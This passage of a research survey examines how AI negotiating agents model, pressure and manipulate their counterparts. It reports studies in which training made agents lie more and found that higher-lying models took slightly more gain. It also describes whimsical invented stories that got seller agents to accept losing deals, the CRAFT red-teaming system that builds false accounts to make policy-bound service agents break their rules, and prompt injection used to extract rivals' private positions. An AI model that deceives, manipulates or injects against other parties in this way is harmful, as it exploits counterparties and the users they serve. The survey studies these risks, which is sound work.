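| Buyer | +0.22 to +0.34 | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Seller | +0.31 to +0.37 | −0.10 to −0.06 |

These results are fairly good evidence that a trained agent can turn knowledge of the other side into concessions. Sellers pushed prices up in every condition, which earned them more when they knew the buyer's limit but left them slightly worse off when they didn't, because they lost so many deals. Some of the difference may come from testing the agents in conditions they had never trained in. Buyers also gained without knowledge of the other side, which suggests that training partly taught them to bargain harder.

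Under the other learning algorithm, the seller became so aggressive that its average price exceeded the buyer's limit. Untrained buyers, who had been getting 63% of the gain from these negotiations, now lost money on average. The seller's share rose by only 0.18, compared with 0.31 under the first algorithm, because its deal rate was 28 percentage points lower. An agent can evidently do much more harm to a weak target without earning more for its owner.

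Training also made agents less honest, although nothing in the reward favored lying. The honesty score fell by about 0.35 for buyers and by 0.44 to 0.72 for sellers. The messages could still be bland. After the researchers trained one copy of the model to play both roles against itself, a seller wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties and asked $7.00 for a bag of salt. The buyer paid $6.50, although its limit was $6.17. When these trained agents faced each other, the seller usually did better than the buyer, and their combined earnings were often lower than those of untrained pairs.

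The training method matters too. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain in completed deals, but they completed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the deal rate but reversed part of the increase in share. Imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms but gave them no information about a particular opponent.

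### What newer models do with exact values

The frontier models of late 2026 more readily use information about the other side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one game, two agents exchanged units of two resources, and each had plenty of the one the other preferred. The researchers told both agents either how the other ranked the resources or exactly how much the other valued each unit.

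In one example, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew the rankings exchanged two units for two, which produced the largest possible total gain. When they knew the exact values, one agent gave one unit and got two in return. It gained more than it would have from the equal exchange, but the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

Across 90 versions of the game, GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the maximum total gain with rankings alone and 91% with exact values. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with rankings alone. With exact values, these models made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the other side's gain and the total. The Salesforce sellers had not bargained like this, perhaps because they were weaker models, or perhaps because a ranked list doesn't show how much to charge. In the car example, the seller would learn from the list to offer the luxury interior,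 but not that the buyer would pay up to $3,000 for it.

For some models, exact values raised the total gain instead of lowering it. The total rose from 72% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 5, despite the example above, and from 69% to 79% for GPT-6 Luna. These agents apparently needed the figures to find good exchanges.

Models differed most when the agents bargained over a single price. Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome by multiplying the two sides' gains:

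score = 4 × (buyer's gain × seller's gain) / (total gain)²

The agents could send six messages, and the last one could only accept or reject. An equal split of the gain scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and a failure to agree scores 0. When the agents knew a deal was possible but didn't know each other's limits, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both averaged 0.71. Knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's score to 0.83 and lowered Grok 4.7's to 0.17, which is about what a 96–4 split would score. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gain evenly.

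Grok 4.7's behavior is closer to what game theory predicts. The agent that sends the fifth message makes the final offer, and if it knows the other side's exact limit, it can leave the other side almost nothing. An owner who cares only about profit might therefore prefer an agent like Grok 4.7, if that agent makes the final offer.

But an agent that knows the other side's limits can also demand too much. In sealed auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price, exact information about everybody's limits cut Claude Opus 5.5's total gain from 95% to 64% of the maximum. Buyers bid too little and sellers asked too much, so profitable trades fell through.

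Erdogan and colleagues gave both sides the same information, so their results don't show how much one agent gains by knowing more than the other. The newest models with published results on that question are still GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both did worse when they knew more than the other agent.

### Scaffolds that track the other side

An agent's owner can also build the modeling into the scaffold instead of relying on the language model to do it unprompted. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold that keeps a running estimate of what the other side wants and plans each round before the agent writes a message. The test used cases from an MBA negotiation course at an American business school.

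The scaffold mainly helped weaker models find better joint deals. In a job negotiation with several issues, copies of the same model negotiated with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80% of the possible joint gain without the scaffold and 90% with it. Grok-3 improved from 85% to 96% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 86%. Pairs of MBA students averaged 87%. GPT-5, from August 2025, already achieved 96% without the scaffold and rose only to 97%. Both sides had the scaffold, so these results show that they found better trades together, not that either gained at the other's expense.

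A second case came closer to testing whether GPT-5 could extract concessions. The students tried to sell it a property, and price was the only issue. GPT-5 took 60% of the gain on average across 68 negotiations. The scaffold raised its share slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 may already have been modeling the students well enough, or modeling may matter little when price is the only issue. In a different job negotiation with seven issues, GPT-5 used the scaffold against students who had just been coached on this kind of problem. The students took 54%, a lead that could also be due to chance.

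Tracking the other side can also make an agent's arithmetic worse. With the scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic accuracy in negotiations over several issues fell from 80% to 57%. The researchers suspect that the extra notes and plans overloaded its context. Even without the scaffold, GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 5.4%. Good arithmetic wasn't essential, though, since Grok-3 got only 15% of its calculations right and was still among the three strongest models in negotiations over several issues when it used the scaffold.

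Models that lied more tended to take slightly more of the gain. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, and Grok-4 had one of about 11%. The researchers estimated that a model with a lie rate 100 percentage points higher than its opponent's would take only about 3 percentage points more of the gain. They found a similar correlation between having a worse reputation and taking more.

The scaffold in Kong, Yang and Hou's *TradeWar* (2026) relies less on the language model's judgment. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, represented six countries that negotiated tariffs and shares of each other's trade over five simulated years. Fixed formulas updated a profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and willingness to concede, based on what it had signed, demanded and delivered. The planner used this profile to avoid proposals that the counterpart would probably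 reject or fail to carry out.

Kong and colleagues built up their agent one module at a time and measured the health of its countries' economies on an index.

| Agent | Final score |
|---|---|
| No added modules | 51.6 |
| Plus memory of past deals | 55.3 |
| Plus profiles of counterparts | 59.0 |
| Plus planning | 63.9 |
| Plus reflection on results | 68.8 |

The profiles added 3.7 points, but this figure might have been different if the researchers had added the modules in another order. The gain may also have come from choosing partners that deliver what they promise, without those partners giving anything up. Against a program that followed fixed rules and should have been easy to model, the full agent scored 63.1, while an agent with memory but no profiles scored 65.4. Each score is an average of only five simulations, so the difference may not mean much.

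### When unequal agents meet

A stronger model often gets a better price from a weaker one, but this may not be because it understood its opponent better. Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured such gaps in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They paired nine models from 2022 to 2025 in every combination and had them negotiate the prices of 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

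OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller. The choice of seller mattered much more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Even so, o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, and GPT-4.1 earned the most total profit, 13 times as much as GPT-3.5. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a summary of the study, reports that weaker sellers lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

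Some of the losses came from buyer agents' own mistakes, which a seller could profit from without predicting them. Stanford HAI describes a buyer agent with a budget of $500 for an iPhone that agreed to pay $900, apparently because this was a discount on the usual $1,000. Buyers with larger budgets also settled for smaller discounts on the same products, even though they had instructions to get the lowest price they could and the seller could not see their budgets.

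Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 bargain against each other and themselves in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Every pair negotiated over the same 600 products, for up to ten rounds each, and a profitable deal was possible for 400 of the products. All the agents' prompts gave the same advice, including to open aggressively and concede slowly. The table shows each model's average share of the gain in completed deals.

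| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% |

As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost on average, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then made fairly large concessions and closed 96% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. It conceded the fastest and ended negotiations the soonest, yet closed the fewest deals of any buyer, at 86%.

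Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's success as price discrimination, in which o3 used a series of offers to discover how much each buyer would pay and charged accordingly. It took 88% of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% when selling to a copy of itself.

But a seller can get different prices from different buyers without learning anything about them. The seller that always concedes, for example, gets $8 from an impatient buyer and $5 from a patient one, although it treats them identically. Similarly, o3 might have opened high and come down at a similar pace against everybody, and Gemini 2.5 Flash might have paid more because it gave in sooner. To test this, researchers could replace o3 with a script that copies its average opening offer and pace. If the script earned as much, o3's modeling of its opponents would have added nothing to its earnings.

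When a profitable deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations, so such lapses can't explain much of the difference between these models. In the 200 cases where no price could suit both sides, however, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. As a seller facing a copy of itself, o3 never did. Persistent pressure thus got some sellers to accept deals they should have refused at any stage, but the results don't show whether o3 picked out the vulnerable sellers or pressed all of them.

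The same question is open for the price gaps between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Project Deal, where owners could also set a price range and a negotiating style for their agents.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, suggests that an owner can't easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions. Employees in six offices each offered a book and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Still, some prompts clearly beat others in the MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), which included over 180,000 negotiations between agents that participants had prompted.

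The agents in Project Swap had more trouble understanding their own owners than trading with each other. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the markets fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners. An agent that understands its owner this poorly may gain more from asking its owner another question than from studying the other side.

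## Messages that make an agent accept a worse deal

A seller whose coffee beans are worth $4 each should refuse to sell them for $2, however good the buyer's reasons are for not paying more. But when the seller is a language model, the buyer's explanation sometimes changes its answer, even though the payoffs are the same.

### The coffee-bean market

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (May 2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested how often this happens. Their market has one seller, which has ten beans and values each at $4, and one buyer, which has $30 and values each bean at $8. The agents have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefits both.

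The buyer's small budget gives it a strong reason to push for a lower price. At $4 it can afford only seven beans, and it can't buy all ten unless the price falls to $3.

| Price per bean | Beans sold | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5 | $10 | $10 |
| $4 | 7 | $28 | $0 |
| $3 | 10 | $50 | −$10 |
| $2 | 10 | $60 | −$20 |

At $2, the seller hands over beans worth $40 and gets $20, so it loses half of what it started with.

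When the researchers asked language models for negotiating tactics, they got conventional ones, such as strategic concessions and appeals to authority. To get stranger ones, they had a model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from marketing to Soviet history, into about 12 strategies, for roughly 30,000 in total. Some strategies had the buyer invent a treaty that capped the price, an emergency that would make the beans worthless, or a technical limit on what it could pay.

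When GPT-5, from August 2025, played both sides without these strategies, neither side made a losing deal in 1,000 negotiations. The researchers then gave the strategies to a GPT-5 buyer and ran thousands of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of them and GPT-5 in 0.5%. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, sold at a loss in 17.1%, and some of its losses were nearly total.

The increase for GPT-5 is probably real. If it also lost money in 0.5% of ordinary negotiations, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 of them would be less than 1%. The other two sellers have no such baseline, and Qwen3-4B may well sell below cost sometimes even in negotiations without strange stories. The loss rate also counts a bean sold for $3.90 the same as one sold for 10 cents.

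### Why strange messages might work

Huang and colleagues suspect that models mainly learn to resist manipulation that works on people. Training text describes tricks that people fall for, human raters judge which messages are threatening, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. A story that few people would believe rarely appears at any of these stages, so a model has no learned response to it and goes along with the premise, as helpful models usually do. The sellers did handle familiar tactics better, holding their price and sometimes naming the tactic in their reasoning.

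This explanation is plausible, but the loss rates don't establish it, because the strategies may have changed the buyer's bids as well as its words. A buyer told to claim a $2 limit will bid $2, while the buyer in the baseline may never have bid below $4. Researchers could separate the two effects by sending the same series of low bids with no message, with ordinary pressure, and with a strange story. If the explanation is right, the strange story should cause most of the losses.

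Researchers could also train a seller to resist invented laws, then test it with other kinds of story. If the seller gave in because the stories were unfamiliar, it should get better at resisting invented laws but remain vulnerable to the other kinds. If it improves equally against all of them, a general readiness to give in is the more likely cause.

It would also help to sort the stories by whether they would justify the price if true. If an emergency were about to make the beans worthless, selling at $2 would be sensible, so the seller's mistake is believing the buyer. But if the buyer's software couldn't pay more than $2, the seller should still keep its beans, which are worth $4 each. A seller that accepts has reasoned badly, and checking the buyer's claim would not have prevented the mistake.

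Huang and colleagues describe a case outside the laboratory in which Wall Street Journal reporters got an agent running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept losing deals, partly by showing it fabricated documents.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against manipulative agents. Some of these agents used carefully designed strategies, and others used whimsical ones. In one task, an assistant scheduled a meeting on a user's behalf with an agent that ranked the user's free times in exactly the opposite order. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely refused to engage with the manipulation, and when they engaged, it led them to accept substantially worse times for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more often.

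In the other task, the models bought a product from a seller. Manipulative sellers got about the same prices as ordinary ones, but the buyers were already giving ordinary sellers almost the whole gain, which left too little to take for this to show resistance. The three newest models negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of purchases and still got a poor deal, so carelessness doesn't explain most of these results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had won about half the gain as a buyer in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery negotiations, where both sides named their opening prices at the same time. In the benchmark, the seller always went first and asked for more than the buyer could accept, so anchoring may explain part of the difference.

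### Searching instead of modeling

The coffee-bean strategies came from encyclopedia articles and a description of the market. Nobody fitted them to a particular seller, and the buyer had no way to predict which would work. The method succeeds through the number and variety of its attempts. (By one measure of repeated phrasing, conversations with the strategies scored 0.47 and ordinary ones 0.85.)

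Blind search like this can replace a model of the target if attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A buyer needs four attempts to have a 50% chance of getting Qwen3-4B to accept a losing deal, compared with 139 for GPT-5 and 347 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The buyer's profit from the search also depends on how many ordinary deals it ruins. Suppose the buyer would normally pay $6 a bean and gain $10, and a successful story lowers the price to $2, for a gain of $60. Against GPT-5, the stories add an average of 0.5% × $50, or $0.25 per negotiation. If they also cause an extra 2.5% of negotiations to fail, the buyer is no better off. Against Qwen3-4B, the buyer would gain slightly more than usual even if all the rest failed, because 17.1% of $60 is $10.26. The loss rates alone therefore don't show whether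 the strategies made money against the stronger models.

The buyer could do much better if some stories work reliably. An average of 0.5% might mean that every strategy has the same small chance of working, or that one strategy in 100 works half the time and the others never do. In the second case, the buyer could rerun the strategies that succeeded, keep one that works half the time, and succeed 100 times as often as the average. Huang and colleagues could distinguish these cases by repeating the successful strategies.

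A buyer that finds a reliable story has learned something about the seller, because it can predict that the story will often work even if it doesn't know why. It might also search for stories in private, on its own copy of the seller's underlying model, and use only the best one in a real negotiation. The real seller could still behave differently because of its prompt and fallback rules.

### Planning around the target's rules

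An agent that knows the target's rules can plan around them instead of trying thousands of messages. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on customer service agents with written policies, such as rules about which flight bookings a customer may cancel. Its system, CRAFT, plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids. One part of CRAFT picks out the relevant rules. Other parts plan a false account that would make the request acceptable and list true details the customer should withhold. A final part holds the conversation and adjusts to the target's replies.

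The researchers tried 20 forbidden airline requests four times each, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on both sides.

| Approach | Target did the forbidden thing |
|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% |
| CRAFT without its analysis of the rules | 55.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% |
| Customer with no special tactics | 42.5% |

CRAFT did 20 percentage points better than emotional pressure, the strongest generic approach. But the 15-point drop when CRAFT ran without its analysis of the rules is the best measure of what modeling the target added. Planning without that analysis beat the ordinary customer by 12.5 points.

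Each figure comes from only 80 conversations, so small differences are weak evidence. For example, removing the plan for a false account lowered CRAFT's success rate to 46.6%, while removing both that plan and the list of details to hide lowered it only to 50.0%. A gap of 15 points is about twice its standard error if the conversations were independent, so it is decent but not conclusive evidence. Across all 25 pairings of five models, CRAFT averaged 61.1% and the ordinary customer 46.7%.

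The airline agent was a weaker model than GPT-5, and it broke its rules for 42.5% of customers who used no tactics, so these figures don't show that planning works 140 times as well as the blind search that beat GPT-5 in 0.5% of negotiations. Success also depended heavily on the request. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, four attempts per request should have succeeded at least once on almost all 20 requests. CRAFT succeeded at least once on 17, and the customer who used no tactics did so on 12.

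CRAFT had much less success with retail agents, whose policy required them to verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. With GPT-4o playing the customer, a GPT-4o agent broke this rule in 2.5% of conversations, compared with none for the ordinary customer. The Qwen2.5 model listed as 70B in the tests was the most vulnerable, breaking the rule in 31.7% of conversations with CRAFT and 18.3% with the ordinary customer.

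Nakash and colleagues also gave CRAFT the target's full policy. That is realistic when the target is an airline that publishes its rules, but a buyer's agent usually can't read a seller's price limit. Because CRAFT works from the rules the target is supposed to follow, it doesn't have to learn how the target actually decides.

### Warmth, dominance and pressure

Tone might change a language model's decision even when a message makes no factual claim. The largest body of evidence comes from the MIT negotiation competition of February 2025. Vaccaro and colleagues report that 278 people wrote prompts for agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and faced all the others, so consistent differences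 in their results came from the prompts.

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and its ratings agreed well with a researcher's. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, where trades across several issues could benefit both sides, they also earned more points overall. But among completed deals alone, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents earned more.

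Dominance is risky because a failed negotiation earns little or nothing. In the chair negotiations, 68% ended in a deal and agents gained an average of $27.64, counting failures as zero, or about $41 per deal. An agent that closed only half its negotiations would have to gain $55 per deal to match that average. MIT Sloan describes an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to gain much. Participants seem to have expected dominance to help, since their prompts became less warm and more dominant on average between the two rounds.

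Warm agents gained less from each deal, so they may have reached more deals by making better offers rather than by sounding friendly. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to keep the offers the same and change only the wording. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth matters less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

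*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested harsher tones, with sellers that begged for a higher price, insulted the buyer or refused nearly every offer. One buyer was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, and another was a much smaller Qwen3-30B model that the researchers had trained to negotiate. A higher reward is better for the buyer.

| Seller | Trained Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4 |
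|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Both buyers did worst against the seller that simply refused, a tactic that requires no insight into the buyer. The three sellers probably conceded at different rates, so the table can't show how much the begging or the insults affected the buyers. But it shows that a strong general-purpose model can handle such sellers much worse than a small model with the right training.

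### Injection, preparation and echoes

Prompt injection was also effective in the MIT competition. "Inject+Voss", the agent that used it to extract other agents' private bargaining positions, was among the best at claiming value. But the competition also scored agents on how their counterparts rated the experience of negotiating with them, and Inject+Voss was in the bottom 12% on that measure, which hurt its overall ranking. The agents kept no memory of each other, so a bad impression had no effect on later negotiations, but it might in a market where the same companies deal with each other repeatedly.

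The same injection might fail against a stronger model. Huang and colleagues describe earlier tests in a simulated market where GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B were significantly vulnerable to prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was nearly immune.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", was prompted to work through its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep this analysis hidden. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it earned the most points in negotiations with several issues and left the second-best impression of any agent. Thinking about the other side may have helped, but its contribution is unclear because the prompt also called for so much other preparation.

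*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes another contest, held in late 2024, in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents' tasks included haggling over fruit, organizing strikes and negotiating alliances. One team's "peace_agent" tried to interfere with its opponents' reasoning more directly, by repeating what they had said they would do with selective changes. The team hoped to exploit language models' tendency to pick up patterns from their context. None of the ranking tables lists an agent by that name, so there is no published result for it unless it competed under another name.

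The contest mostly rewarded mutual gains, which would not have suited such a strategy. The winner looked for common ground while tracking its own expected profit. "MegaMind", an entry that used the history of play to choose a personality to counter its opponents, ranked first in the main evaluation. When the six finalists played each other, it came last by Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, and fourth by three other methods. Its way of reading opponents may have worked better against the organizers' characters than against strong agents, but a final with six agents is too small to tell.

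## Steering an agent that learns from the interaction

When a seller adjusts its prices based on what sold, a buyer might turn down a good deal today so that the seller opens lower next week. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the buyer has to predict both the seller's next price and how the seller learns.

An agent can learn from its interactions if its owner retrains the underlying model on records of them or adds the records to its context. Other agents follow an explicit learning rule. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already use algorithms to make decisions. Theorists know most about explicit rules, and their results help interpret the experiments with language models.

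### Regret and swap regret

Suppose that a target and a steering agent have played T rounds of a game. Write aₜ for the steering agent's action in round t, bₜ for the target's action, and u(a, b) for what the target earns. Two formulas measure how much the target could have gained by choosing differently:

regret = max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

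Regret compares what the target earned in total with what it would have earned by playing the single best action in every round. In swap regret, π is any rule that consistently replaces some actions with others, such as "play paper wherever you played rock". One such rule replaces every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than regret. Both formulas hold the steering agent's past actions fixed.

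A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on, whatever the other side does. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same standard for swap regret. Several simple algorithms have no regret, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. All such algorithms must randomize because, as Hartline explains, an opponent who can predict the learner's next move with certainty can make that move the wrong one in every round.

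### Misleading a no-regret learner

A no-regret learner can still lose out to an agent that knows how it learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this with a small game. The first number in each cell is the steering agent's payoff, and the 0.1 could be any small positive number.

| Steering agent | Target plays left | Target plays middle | Target plays right |
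|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering agent wants to play bottom while the target plays right, which earns it 2. But the target's best response to bottom is middle, which gives the steering agent −2. Committing to a fixed mix of top and bottom doesn't help. If the steering agent plays top with probability p, the target prefers middle when p is below 0.5, right when p is between 0.5 and about 0.91, and left above that. The steering agent averages 2 − 4p against right, which is zero at p = 0.5 and negative above it. It always gets zero against left. Its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing first, is therefore 0.

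Suppose the target always plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far. The steering agent plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Steering agent plays | Target plays | Steering agent's total | Target's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

The steering agent averages 0.90 a round, compared with 0 for the best fixed policy. Its play in the first half brings the target's total payoff for middle down to −500. Middle is the target's best response throughout the second half, but its total takes all 500 rounds to recover, so the target plays right instead.

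The target earned 0 in total, and its best single action would also have earned 0, so it has no external regret. But if it had played middle every time it played right, it would have earned 450 more, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round.

Real no-regret algorithms randomize, and they switch actions more gradually than this target does. Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works against a class of these algorithms, including multiplicative weights, that rarely play an action whose total past payoff is clearly behind another's. The steering agent needs to know the target's payoffs and that the target weights old and new rounds equally, but not which algorithm in the class it faces.

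### Why low swap regret prevents this

Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner escapes the trap because it, in effect, keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches to right in round 551, it starts a new record, in which middle would earn 1 a round and right earns 0. It soon moves to middle, and the steering agent starts losing 2 a round.

Deng and colleagues prove that this protection is general. Against a no-swap-regret learner, no plan earns the steering agent more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. They group the rounds by the target's action. Across the rounds in which the target played right, the steering agent played some mix of top and bottom. If right was not a best response to that mix, the target could have gained by swapping it for another action, so a no-swap-regret learner can't have many such rounds. If right was a best response,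 the steering agent averaged at most its Stackelberg value in those rounds, because that value is the most it can earn from any mix to which the target best-responds. The same argument applies to left and middle.

They also show that, under mild assumptions, the steering agent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing the same mixed strategy every round. So a steering agent facing a no-swap-regret learner still benefits from knowing the target's payoffs, but gains nothing more from knowing how it learns.

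*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse. If an algorithm has a swap regret of R on some sequence of rounds, there is a game in which a steering agent can earn R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value allows. An algorithm therefore resists this kind of manipulation across all such games exactly when its swap regret is low. But the proof builds a game to fit the algorithm's weakness, so a steering agent might not be able to exploit that weakness in a particular market.

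Low swap regret isn't hard to achieve. A standard construction runs one ordinary no-regret learner for each action, and each of these learns what to play in place of its own action. The algorithm then weights them so that it consults each learner exactly as often as it plays that learner's action. With k actions, payoffs that span a range of h, and n rounds, the average swap regret is at most

2h √(k ln k / n)

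For three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.23 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.023 after 100,000. The bound at 1,000 rounds already rules out the misled target's 0.45. But two companies' agents may negotiate only a few dozen times, and the bound guarantees almost nothing over so few rounds.

A small regret for the target can also mean a large gain for the steering agent. In one of Hartline's examples, the target chooses between an action that earns it nothing and one that earns it a small amount, such as 0.01. The steering agent's Stackelberg value is 0, but it gets 1 whenever the target picks the worse action. A target with an average swap regret of 0.01 could pick the worse action every round.

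### A cap on manipulation can leave the target with little

The theorem limits what the steering agent earns, but the target may still do badly. In Chicken, a driver who always goes straight teaches a no-swap-regret learner to swerve. The learner then earns 1 and the other driver earns 4. The learner has no swap regret because going straight would have caused a crash.

A target that keeps its regret low may not cooperate even when cooperating would earn it more points. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Each time a learner cooperates, it adds at least 1 to its regret, so a no-regret learner must eventually defect in almost every round. This happens even against tit for tat, where steady cooperation would earn it 3 points a round instead of 1. Regret doesn't reflect this loss because it is calculated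 with the other player's past moves held fixed, although tit for tat would have moved differently if the learner had.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract problems in which both sides do better when the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate. But they also give a good reason to choose a no-swap-regret algorithm when the learner doesn't know what its opponent wants, because no other algorithm does at least as well in the long run against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. Multiplicative weights lacks this guarantee in some games. They prove that all no-swap-regret algorithms allow an opponent the same set of long-run outcomes, so a steering agent gains nothing by finding out which of them the learner uses.

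### Private values, sequences of moves and several learners

Bargaining differs from these games because a buyer usually knows something the seller doesn't, such as how much the good is worth to it this time. Game theorists call games with private information Bayesian, and the danger is greater in them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Braverman and colleagues that an auctioneer can take a bidder's entire gain if the bidder uses a standard no-regret algorithm.

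Mansour and colleagues show that, in some simple games, running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value the buyer might have fails as a defense. The difficulty is that "swap" no longer has one clear meaning. Suppose a buyer bids high half the time, whether its value is high or low. It might be alternating between "always bid high" and "always bid low", or between "bid high only when the value is high" and "bid high only when the value is low". The average bids are the same in both cases, but a rule that replaces one plan with another gives different results.

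*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a form of swap regret for these settings. It splits the average record of play into pairs of fixed strategies, one for each side, and measures how much the target would gain by best-responding within each pair, using the split that makes this gain smallest. Keeping this quantity low is necessary and sufficient to hold the other side to its Stackelberg value in Bayesian games and in games where players move in sequence, such as poker and bargaining. The paper gives efficient algorithms for keeping it low, but computing this quantity for a given record of play is NP-hard, so an owner may find it easier to run a safe algorithm than to audit somebody else's.

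Several learners can be vulnerable together even if each is safe on its own. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace owner with more data than any of its sellers. If every seller runs its own no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner may still profit by varying its behavior over time. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers, which would let them act as one learner, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators restrict what they can share. The paper presents algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness, but in every round the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are all best responses to each other. The paper proves that no fast method exists in general unless finding Nash equilibria is itself easy.

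### Shaping what the target learns

In the game with top and bottom, a person worked out the steering agent's plan in advance. Opponent-shaping methods aim to let an agent find such plans itself. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent improves its policy in small steps and calculates how each change would affect the target's next learning step.

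A simple case shows the difference this makes. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. Let the target cooperate with probability c in every round. The steering agent cooperates with probability r after the target has cooperated, and otherwise defects. Over a long game, their averages are

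steering agent: 1 + (3 − r)c

target: 1 + (3r − 1)c

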